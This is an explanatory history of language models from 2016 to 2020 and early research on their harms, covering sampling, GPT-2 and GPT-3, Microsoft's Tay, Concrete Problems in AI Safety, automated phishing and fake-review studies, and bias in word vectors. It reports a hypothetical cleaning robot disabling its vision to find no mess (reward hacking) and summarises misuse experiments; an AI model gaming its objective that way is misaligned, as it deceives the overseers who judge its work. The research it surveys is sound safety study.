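# Early concern about harmful behaviour in large language models, 2016 to 2020, and the first safety work on it

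## What were language models like before GPT-3?

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it can write by repeating that prediction. Between 2016 and mid-2020, these programs went from producing isolated, roughly plausible sentences to producing news articles that readers had trouble telling from human work. In the same years, researchers at the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI and elsewhere began to ask what harm the programs could do. Most of their fears, tests and attempted fixes concerned GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, and GPT-3, which followed in May 2020. How alarming these systems looked depended heavily on how they worked and how capable they were.

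### Predicting the next token

The unit of prediction is the token, a word or a fragment of a word. GPT-2 has a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and for any text so far it assigns each of them a probability of coming next. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, express the probability of a whole text $x$ as the product of these single steps:

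$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ are the tokens in order. During training, the program goes through real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. Developers could use so much training text because nobody has to label it, since the correct answer at each step is the next token in the text.

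Suppose the prompt, the text that a user gives the model to continue, is "She poured the tea into a", and only three tokens can come next: "cup" with a probability of 60 per cent, "mug" with 30 and "shoe" with 10. The model outputs only these probabilities. A separate step called sampling uses them to pick a token, and the user or developer chooses the sampling method. A random draw weighted by the probabilities picks "shoe" one time in ten.

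Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the odds. The model first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature $t$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

At $t = 1$ the probabilities don't change. At $t = 0.5$ the three tokens' probabilities are about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the shoe becomes very unlikely. At $t = 2$ they are about 47, 33 and 19 per cent.

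Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k = 2$, "cup" rises to 67 per cent, "mug" rises to 33 per cent, and "shoe" is excluded. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used this method with $k = 10$ to write stories. It argued that sampling from all tokens lets in very unlikely words, and that a model continues badly from such mistakes because its training did not include them. Radford and colleagues used $k = 40$ for the samples in the GPT-2 paper.

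A fixed $k$ keeps too many tokens after some prompts and too few after others. After "Once upon a", the token "time" might hold 97 per cent of the probability, but top-k with $k = 2$ would still keep a poor runner-up. After "She opened the box and found a", hundreds of words would fit, but the same setting would discard all but two. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling to fix this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share $p$. With $p = 0.8$, it keeps "cup" and "mug" for the tea prompt, which together reach 90 per cent, and only "time" for "Once upon a".

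These sampling settings could make the same model look broken or impressive, so the results of any test of how convincing its text was depended partly on them. Holtzman and colleagues gave the second-largest version of GPT-2 the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, a prompt that OpenAI had made famous. When they searched for a highly probable continuation, the output repeated the name of a Mexican university endlessly. When they sampled from the model's full probability distribution, the text drifted to "Bolivian Cavalleros" and a professor talking to Sky News about lunch. They blamed the second failure on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. If the tail holds only 1 per cent of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage still has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least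 one token from it.

### From recurrent networks to GPT-3

In 2016 the best language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of what came before. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained a series of them at Google on about 0.8 billion words of news. They measured progress by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 30 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Their best single model lowered the record from 51.3 to 30.0. The training sentences were shuffled, so the model could not learn how one sentence leads to the next. A typical sentence from their combined models says that coffee and cacao products "can do no harm on the body". Jozefowicz and colleagues mention in passing that they discarded short and "politically incorrect" sentences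 before printing a selection.

A year later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found an early sign that such text could be steered. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, they trained a recurrent model at OpenAI on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy, though they had not trained the model to do this. When they fixed the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the model wrote reviews to match, though it sometimes lapsed when the unit was set to negative.

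Recurrent networks had a built-in bottleneck. Each step needs the result of the step before, so the work on a long passage cannot run in parallel, and a link between distant words has to survive every step in between. The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, designed for translation, removes the recurrence. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

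$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in each key. In the tea example, the position after "into a" can draw directly on "poured" and "tea". Attention connects any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are, and the computer can process all positions at once during training. In a model that writes text, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions.

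Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained OpenAI's first GPT, a transformer, in two stages, described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. In pretraining, the model learned to predict the next token in over 7,000 unpublished books. In fine-tuning, they trained it further on labelled examples of one task, such as choosing the right ending for a story. The result beat the previous best systems on 9 of 12 tasks. At Google, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used the same two stages in *BERT*, but for pretraining they hid words in a text and had the model recover them from the context on both sides. Starting from the pretrained model, reproducing any result in their paper took at most an hour on a single specialised Google processor. BERT suited tasks like classifying text and finding answers in a passage, while GPT's design was a more natural fit for continuing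 a text from left to right.

OpenAI's GPT-2 kept the design of GPT but was more than ten times as large. Radford and colleagues trained it on 8 million web pages, which they collected by following links that had earned at least three points from users of the discussion site Reddit. They took this as a rough sign that a person had found the page worth reading. They then tested the model without fine-tuning. In this "zero-shot" use, the model gets no training on the task and must rely on the prompt alone. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and let the model continue. Removing "TL;DR:" cut the summary score by 6.4 points.

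Models then grew faster. The graphics-chip maker Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model of 8.3 billion parameters in 2019. Microsoft followed with the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* announcement called it the largest model ever published and offered a small group of academics a private demonstration. GPT-3 followed three months later and was ten times larger. It trained on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) justified the expense partly by evidence that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, a regularity known as a scaling law. They found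 that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few dozen examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent model | February 2016 | 1.04 billion | Jozefowicz and colleagues |
| GPT | June 2018 | 117 million | Radford and colleagues |
| BERT (two sizes) | October 2018 | 110 and 340 million | Devlin and colleagues |
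| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | Radford and colleagues |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | Microsoft |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | Brown and colleagues |

Parameter counts can be misleading when models have different designs. Google's 2016 model had more parameters than BERT, but 820 million of them were in the final layer, which had to score a vocabulary of nearly 800,000 words. OpenAI first listed the four versions of GPT-2 at 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters, but by August 2019 it was listing the same versions at 124, 355, 774 and 1,558 million. Later research uses both sets of figures.

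### What GPT-2 could and could not do

GPT-2's most quoted score comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" were changed to "small", it would refer to the suitcase. Guessing scores 50 per cent, and no system did much better than that at a contest in 2016. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, reports that the model scored 70.7 per cent, compared with a previous record of 63.7 per cent and at least 92 per cent for people.

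That was a clear advance, but on a small test. GPT-2 answered 193 of the 273 questions correctly, and three more or fewer correct answers would change its score by about a percentage point. Leaked answers do not explain the result, since Radford and colleagues found that the training text revealed the answer to only one question. It is more doubtful that the result showed common sense. By November 2019 a fine-tuned system had reached 90.1 per cent, and Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded that a program could solve it without the ability it was meant to measure.

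GPT-2 was poor at recalling facts. When Radford and colleagues tested it on questions people had typed into a search engine, it answered 4.1 per cent correctly. On the 1 per cent of questions where it assigned its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time. It correctly named Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, with a probability of 83.4 per cent. But it wrongly gave California as the largest American state by land area, with a probability of 59.2 per cent, and Montana as the state on Montana's western border. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article, and they muddled details such as how many cars had crashed. Radford and colleagues wrote that, for practical purposes, its zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able".

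OpenAI reported that GPT-2 took a few tries to produce a good sample, and that about half its samples were reasonable on subjects well covered in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. It repeated itself, changed topic without warning, and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI acknowledged that it had hand-picked the samples in the announcement, but the paper also prints some that nobody selected. One continues a military history with a Captain James J. Dall, "born in Virginia in 1829 during the Revolution", who joined the army at about seven. The grammar, tone and period detail are right, but the dates are absurd. By comparison, the strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

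GPT-2 was fluent but unreliable, and this combination matters most when considering harm. Its errors made it little use to a reader who wanted to know what happened in a car crash, but someone who wanted a few hundred angry comments under a news story might not mind them.

### Three kinds of worry

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using a model for a bad purpose, when the model works as that person wishes. OpenAI listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

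Harmful output is abusive, biased, false or private text that a model produces whether or not its user wanted it. A model that predicts web pages well will also predict the prejudices in them, and a harmless prompt can bring them out. Concerns about harmful output and deliberate misuse were not clearly separated at first. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 until November 2019, citing the danger of "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", a phrase that covers both deliberate propaganda and harmful text that the user didn't ask for. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues treated misuse and bias under separate headings.

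The remaining worry concerns systems that act against their makers' intentions. Alignment is the effort to prevent this by making an AI system do what its designers or users intend. GPT-2 gave little direct cause for alarm, since it only continued text, but a gap between its training goal and the intended one was already visible. The model was trained to produce probable text. "California" is a probable-sounding answer to a question about large American states, but the person asking wanted a true answer. In a text generator, this gap produces wrong answers. People feared that in a more capable system, trained to pursue goals and able to act on them, it could produce behaviour that its makers did not want and could not easily stop.

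A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others. Keeping a model private can hinder a forger but doesn't change the model's biases. Training a public model not to produce abusive text helps its ordinary users, but a forger with a copy can undo that training by fine-tuning the model.

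## What harm did researchers expect before GPT-2?

Between 2016 and 2018, specialists in different fields often worried about different harms from AI. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, wrote about prejudice and privacy. Security specialists wrote about fraud and propaganda. Alignment researchers mainly discussed agents that take actions, such as robots. None of the main documents from these years focuses on a general-purpose text generator, although Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it posted offensive tweets.

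### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at young adults on Twitter. According to its profile, it would become "smarter" as more people talked to it. Reuters' *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016) reports that users bombarded Tay with racist and sexist comments, that Tay repeated them, and that Microsoft shut it down early the next morning. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reported that Tay had denied the Holocaust and used offensive terms for a prominent female game developer.

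Many of Tay's nastiest tweets were copied from users who told it to "repeat after me", which required no learning, according to a press report based on a search of its more than 96,000 tweets. The report is held in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures. *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) gave a different account, saying that Tay had picked up racial slurs from its training content and then spread them. Both accounts may be partly right, but they call for different fixes. Removing a feature that repeats whatever users type is much easier than controlling what a program learns from thousands of strangers.

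Microsoft at first called Tay a "machine learning project, designed for human engagement" and said it was working on a fix. In a fuller apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company blamed an attack by trolls and took responsibility for not having foreseen it. In December 2016 it launched a successor, Zo, which told a BuzzFeed News reporter during a conversation about healthcare that the Quran was violent. Trolls are a good explanation for Tay's worst tweets, but they don't explain Zo's remark well.

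### Accidents and the cleaning robot

Three months after Tay, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems that became a standard reference. The paper dealt with accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, or the right objective may be impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the system may do harm while learning, or because it learned from poor or unrepresentative data. Their running example was a fictional robot that cleans an office.

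| Problem | Where the trouble starts | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective ignores most of the surroundings | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People can rarely check what they really want | Throw out a stray phone like a sweet wrapper |
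| Safe exploration | The system learns by trying things | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | Use office habits on a factory floor |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) shows why harmful side effects are hard to prevent. Suppose a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in its path. The designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else the robot shouldn't damage. A more general approach is to penalise any change to the room, by subtracting from the reward some measure of the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between its current state $s_i$ and its initial state $s_0$. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that other people made to the room. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing,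 but "nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause damage.

Amodei and colleagues say almost nothing about language in making the case for this agenda. Their overview mentions "speech systems" only as an example of low risk, because systems that merely output a recommendation to a person have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a machine that runs an industrial process can do damage that people may be unable to correct. By that standard, a program that only wrote text was not a priority. Tay does not fit this distinction well. It controlled only its own tweets, but those tweets were the harm, and some users wanted the very behaviour that Microsoft did not intend. *Concrete Problems* set security aside as a separate subject, though it supported that work too. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared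 three of the definitions with real cases, looking for aspects of each failure that existing frameworks did not adequately cover.

The cleaning robot example was also a reply to sceptics. Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals, and critics found it speculative and imprecise. Amodei and colleagues partly agreed. They thought people could discuss accidents usefully without such extreme scenarios, and they chose problems on which researchers could already run experiments. Of the problems on their list, scalable oversight later mattered most for text, because people who wanted to train language models on human preferences had to use a limited amount of human judgement efficiently.

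### Phishing tweets and restaurant reviews

Meanwhile, other researchers were showing that text generators could already deceive people if the text was short and readers did not expect much of it.

In August 2016 Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, presented a system called SNAP_R at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The system automated spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a deceptive message to its recipient. It used recurrent networks and simpler statistical models to write tweets on subjects the target had posted about, each with a link. In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, they reported a success rate of between 30 and 66 per cent in a trial on 90 users with harmless links, compared with 5 to 14 per cent for earlier bulk phishing and 45 per cent for large-scale spear phishing by hand.

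The range is so wide because programs click on links too. Social media companies, for example, visit the links that users post to check them against blacklists. Seymour and Tully (2018) explain in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* that every link in the trial received a visit. They could attribute 30 per cent to people who had clicked through Twitter's own site. Another 36 per cent came from countries where they thought automatic visitors were unlikely. The true rate could therefore be well below or well above the 45 per cent for manual campaigns. A click is also a weak measure of deception, since an attacker gains nothing until the victim hands over a password or installs something.

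A second test compared the tool over two hours with one person, who used messages prepared in advance for a particular group of users.

| | Person | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| People targeted | 129 | 819 |
| Posts per minute | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| Clicks, at most | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per target, at most | 38% | 34% |

The last row follows from the others and changes the meaning of the result. Seymour and Tully wrote that their system outperformed a human, and it did get more than five times as many clicks in total, but per message it did slightly worse than a person using prepared text. The tool's advantage was speed, and Twitter's limit on automated posting reduced even that. The study also doesn't establish how much the generated wording contributed, because the full tool chose its targets and timed its posts too. When Seymour and Tully switched off the timing, the click rate fell sharply.

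Seymour and Tully had chosen Twitter, where odd English was less noticeable because readers were used to broken English in posts limited to 140 characters. An earlier project had tried to trick phishers with 41 generated emails and received two replies, because the English was noticeably odd. Seymour and Tully expected criminals to have similar abilities in the near future. McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016) saw no reason to think that criminals were using such a system yet.

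Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, relied on the same tolerance. Businesses were already paying people to write fake reviews, at $1 to $10 each on Yelp according to earlier research. The University of Chicago team trained a recurrent network on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews to see whether it could replace those writers. They accepted that such networks could not write long passages that passed for human work, but argued that restaurant reviews are short and cover few subjects. One review generated at a high temperature described a veggie burger as "so delicious that I didn't spell it!!"

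They first tested the reviews against detection software. One detector used 77 linguistic features, such as sentence length and the share of positive words, and was trained on reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious. At the temperature that suited the attacker best, it caught 58 per cent of the generated reviews, but only 18 per cent of the reviews it flagged were generated. About one review in eight in the test data was fake, so these figures imply that the detector also flagged roughly a third of the honest reviews, too many for a review site to use it. A plagiarism check did no better. With a threshold that let through 95 per cent of real reviews, 96 per cent of the generated ones passed, so the network was not simply copying its training text.

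Yao and colleagues then paid people to read sets of 20 reviews, up to five of them generated, and mark the fakes. In the condition that fooled readers most, they caught 16 per cent of the generated reviews, and most of the reviews they marked as fake were real. Repetition helped readers identify generated reviews more often than spelling mistakes did. In a further survey, readers who took a review for real also rated its usefulness from 1 to 5. Generated reviews averaged 3.15 and real ones 3.28. This comparison slightly favours the generated reviews, because it leaves out those that readers had caught.

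*Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that the network drew its first drafts at random, so a draft could be irrelevant to the restaurant and need correcting afterwards. Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence based on how often particular characters appear, because a network of limited size cannot store everything about its training text and the loss affects those frequencies. They reported that a detector trained to find these traces was highly accurate, and that avoiding it would take an attacker more and more computing power for less and less benefit. However, the detector had to be trained on examples of the attacker's output, and the argument depended on attackers having only small models. Later tests of whether people and software could recognise GPT-2's text would raise both issues again.

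### What language researchers feared

Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, tried to start a discussion of ethics in a field that had barely had one. They searched the field's main archive of papers for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results, one of which was a book review. They attributed this lack of discussion to the field's history of working mostly on newspapers and novels, at a distance from the writers. Researchers were now using social media posts by living people, whom the results could affect.

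Hovy, a computer scientist, and Spruit, a philosopher of technology, described several ways language technology could do harm. A model treats all language as if it resembled its training text, so it works less well for people whose language differs. They called this exclusion, and cited findings that systems at the time were significantly less accurate on the language of young people and ethnic minorities. They used the term overgeneralisation for a model's false conclusions about people. A wrong guess about age might lead to a funny email congratulating a 30-year-old on retiring, but a wrong guess about religion or sexual orientation may be more serious. They suggested that developers ask whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. They also warned that researchers could do harm through their choice of what to study. English received far more attention than other languages, and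 for 11 of the 31 most common languages in a sample of tweets, researchers had no collection of sentences with their grammar marked up.

Hovy and Spruit also discussed dual use, where a technique with good uses may also have bad ones. Methods that identify the author of a historical text can also expose an anonymous dissident. Software that decodes slang can help a censor, and methods that detect fake reviews can also be used to write them. Hovy and Spruit thought individual researchers could do little about this alone, and called for a joint effort by the field. Several of their points apply to GPT-2. The Reddit users whose votes selected its training pages are not representative of people in general, and the model produced guesses about facts when no answer would have been better.

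Yet the two thought that public debate about AI swung between dismissing the technology and exaggerating its dangers, and they suggested that frequent coverage made those dangers seem more important than they were. They wanted, in part, to take the subject back from people who did not work in it. The first workshop on ethics in natural language processing followed in 2017.

Henderson and colleagues, most of them at McGill University, tested some of these concerns experimentally. They ran software that detects hateful and offensive language on four collections of conversations used to train chatbots. It flagged 3.6 per cent of the Twitter data as offensive, 4.5 per cent of political discussions on Reddit, 2.3 per cent of film dialogue and 0.1 per cent of technical-support chat about the Ubuntu operating system. The figures are rough because the software initially misclassified talk of "killing"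 a computer process as hate speech, and the researchers had to correct for this.

They then trained two recurrent dialogue models on the Twitter data. When one model searched for highly probable replies, the software flagged 0.2 per cent of its output as offensive. When they sampled from the same model at random, the figure was 4.1 per cent, slightly higher than in the training data. For the other model, the figure rose from 0.5 to 3.6 per cent. A developer who checked only the most probable replies would have missed most of the offensive output.

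Henderson and colleagues also tested for gender bias. They trained a language model on the news collection that Google's researchers had used in 2016, and had it continue from 100 job titles, half stereotypically male and half stereotypically female. Of the gendered words that followed, 75 per cent were male after the male jobs and 72 per cent after the female jobs. The researchers then tried word vectors (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model) from which others had removed some of the gender associations. The rest of the model still learned from the same news, and the two figures fell by only one to two percentage points. The GPT-3 paper reported a similar test with occupations in 2020.

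Small changes to an input could also change a model's reply. When the researchers wrote that the film *Inside Out* was really funny, a dialogue model replied that it could not stop laughing, but when they misspelt the title as "Insde Out", it replied that it had not found the film funny. A safety test that uses one wording is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to another. The same problem arose with prompts for later models.

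The privacy experiment best anticipated later findings. Henderson and colleagues hid ten pairs of secret phrases among 10,000 exchanges from the Ubuntu data, to stand in for passwords that a home assistant might overhear and later learn from. When they gave the trained model the first half of a pair, it produced the second half with nearly 100 per cent accuracy. Secrets made of words that were common in the rest of the data were harder to extract. The experiment tested what later researchers called memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce its training text word for word, but it was small and artificial. The model was tiny by later standards, and the researchers knew exactly what to type. In late 2020, other researchers recovered personal details from GPT-2 that nobody had planted in its training data.

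On safety, Henderson and colleagues borrowed the idea of accidents from *Concrete Problems* and applied it to a kind of system that Amodei and colleagues had rated as low-risk. A car's voice assistant only makes recommendations, but if it announces a sharp left turn at the wrong speed, the driver may follow it. The paper raised similar concerns about chatbots that give medical advice or talk to people with depression. Henderson and colleagues doubted that anyone could guarantee a safe chatbot, since that would require a complete definition of safe conversation. They proposed instead to train a second model to recognise unsafe replies, and then to put an upper limit on how often the chatbot produces a reply that the second model would reject. This guarantee would depend on how accurately the second model recognised unsafe replies.

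Henderson and colleagues also wanted developers to publish their trained models, and they treated this openness as part of research ethics. No one had a reliable automatic measure of conversation quality, so outsiders could judge a chatbot fairly only by talking to it. Without access, they had to trust examples that its makers had picked. Within three months, a much larger group was asking whether openness might be dangerous.

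### Malicious use and the case for publishing less

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) drew on a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included academics, security specialists, a civil-liberties campaigner at the Electronic Frontier Foundation and several people from OpenAI. Among them was Dario Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI from Google after *Concrete Problems* and was later an author of the GPT-2 paper. The group considered only deliberate harm, from technology that existed at least in the laboratory or was plausible within five years, and expected AI to change the threats people face in three ways.

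*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats, because a trained system does a task cheaply and its owner can copy it. Its main example was spear phishing. Attackers reserve spear phishing for valuable targets because researching a victim and writing a plausible message takes skilled labour. If software did part of the work, more people could attempt it, against more victims, perhaps without speaking the victims' language. Attackers might also become more willing to do harm if automation kept them anonymous and at a distance from the people they hurt.

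Researchers expected AI to make new threats practical. It could convincingly mimic a stranger's voice, which few people can do, or steer every drone in a large swarm, which no team could do by hand. They also expected defenders who used AI to acquire its weaknesses. For example, a few altered pixels can make a self-driving car misread a stop sign.

Finally, AI would change the typical attack. Criminals had long had to choose between mass phishing, which takes little effort but rarely works, and tailored phishing, which works better but takes time. If AI weakened that trade-off, the typical attack would become more effective, more closely targeted and harder to trace. Brundage and colleagues cited the ZeroFOX experiment as a troubling proof of concept. Its figures are better evidence that AI would increase the scale of attacks than that it would make them more persuasive, given how well one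 person did with prepared messages.

The authors gave more space to forged video and audio than to generated text, because a recording usually settles an argument about what happened. They expected people to use generated text to impersonate others and sway opinion, and they warned of "large-scale production of persuasive but false content". They thought software might write fake news stories, as it already wrote routine reports on sport and finance. It might also send voters messages fitted to their personalities, or flood a channel with so much noise that real information became hard to find.

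They noted that propaganda does not require AI. Bots had already influenced news coverage and political beliefs, they wrote, but it was unclear how far bots had succeeded in shaping public opinion. Even if bots only made people trust less of what they read online, that would suit authoritarian governments. They expected that, in the long run, protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

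Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, though they added that victims could not easily tell AI from ordinary automation or human work. In a survey they cited, 62 per cent of people at a Black Hat conference expected AI-based attacks within a year. That figure reflects the worries of security professionals, whose job is to think about attacks.

The recommendation about publication was the most relevant to later events. AI researchers usually shared their methods and often their code, and others reproduced new algorithms within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some results, as computer-security researchers do when they give a company time to repair a flaw before announcing it. They suggested assessing risks before publication in especially sensitive areas, sharing some work only with trusted organisations,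 or letting customers use a system through a central provider without access to its technical details.

They offered these as questions and raised several objections themselves. Openness lets researchers build on each other's work. A formal risk assessment might be premature while few critical systems relied on AI and nobody knew which research was most dangerous. Restricting code might slow a less capable attacker, but a determined and well-funded one could steal it. A company could also use misuse as a pretext for protecting its commercial position, so they wanted anyone who withheld research to explain why publicly. At the workshop, some participants had said that technical researchers might avoid the subject for fear of damaging their field's reputation, reducing its funding or bringing regulation too soon.

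Two months later, in April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which set out the principles it promised to follow in its work on artificial general intelligence. It defined this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised to provide "public goods", which at the time included publishing most of its research. But it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

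The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that advocating safety would not be enough to influence how the technology developed. A laboratory with that strategy has both commercial and safety reasons to keep its work private, the conflict Brundage and colleagues had warned about. The Charter did not specify what kind of system OpenAI would hold back or how it would decide.

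## What harmful output did tests find in the models themselves?

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers tested what language software produced when nobody intended harm. They found stereotypes first in word vectors, a basic component of such software, and then in text written by GPT-2. GPT-2 also produced abusive text after prompts that contained no abuse, and it could reproduce passages of its training text, including private people's contact details.

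### Stereotypes in word vectors

A program computes a vector for each word, often about 300 numbers long, from the contexts in which the word appears, so words with similar contexts get similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can use arithmetic to complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to".

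Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the same arithmetic produced the analogy in their title. The vectors came from Google News, where one might expect little bias because professional journalists wrote much of the text. To see how typical that analogy was, the researchers had a program generate 150 word pairs related in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers about each pair. Of these, 72 pairs, such as "queen" and "king", were judged appropriate by at least five workers, and 29 pairs, such as "nurse" and "surgeon", were judged to be stereotypes by at least five.

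The researchers worried about what would happen when other software used the vectors. In one hypothetical case, a search engine ranks the web pages of two computer science students that differ only in the names John and Mary. The vectors place "computer programmer" closer to "John" than to "Mary", so a search engine that relied on them might put John's page first. Developers were already using word vectors to rank documents and analyse opinions.

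Gender showed up as a direction in the space of vectors, so Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to subtract it. They estimated the direction $g$ from ten pairs such as "she" and "he". For each word that ought to be neutral, they removed the part of the vector $\vec{w}$ that lies along $g$ and rescaled the rest:

$$\vec{w}_{\text{new}} = \frac{\vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g}{\lVert \vec{w} - (\vec{w}\cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

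The researchers then adjusted the gendered pairs so that "nurse", for example, was equally close to "he" and "she". They reported that the method greatly reduced the stereotypes and kept the vectors useful for other tasks. One difficulty was that gender also affects links between words that don't mention it. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their measure gender accounted for 67 per cent of its similarity to "softball".

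Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan adapted psychology's Implicit Association Test in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). In the original test, people sort words as fast as they can. They are quicker when they put flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than the other way round. The researchers replaced reaction time with cosine similarity, which measures how closely two word vectors point in the same direction.

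Their test compares two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, with two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. For each target word $w$, it first computes how much closer the word is to $A$ than to $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{a}) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(\vec{w},\vec{b})$$

The effect size $d$ is the gap between the two target sets, divided by the standard deviation across all the target words:

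$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Here is an example with invented similarities, where $A$ contains male words and $B$ contains female words.

| Target word | Set | Similarity to male words | Similarity to female words | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| programmer | $X$ | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| engineer | $X$ | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
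| nurse | $Y$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| librarian | $Y$ | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

The set averages are 0.15 and −0.15, a gap of 0.30. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the four values, about 0.158, gives $d \approx 1.9$, close to the maximum of 2. If every value of $s$ were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.9. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two sets separate, but not how strong the associations are.

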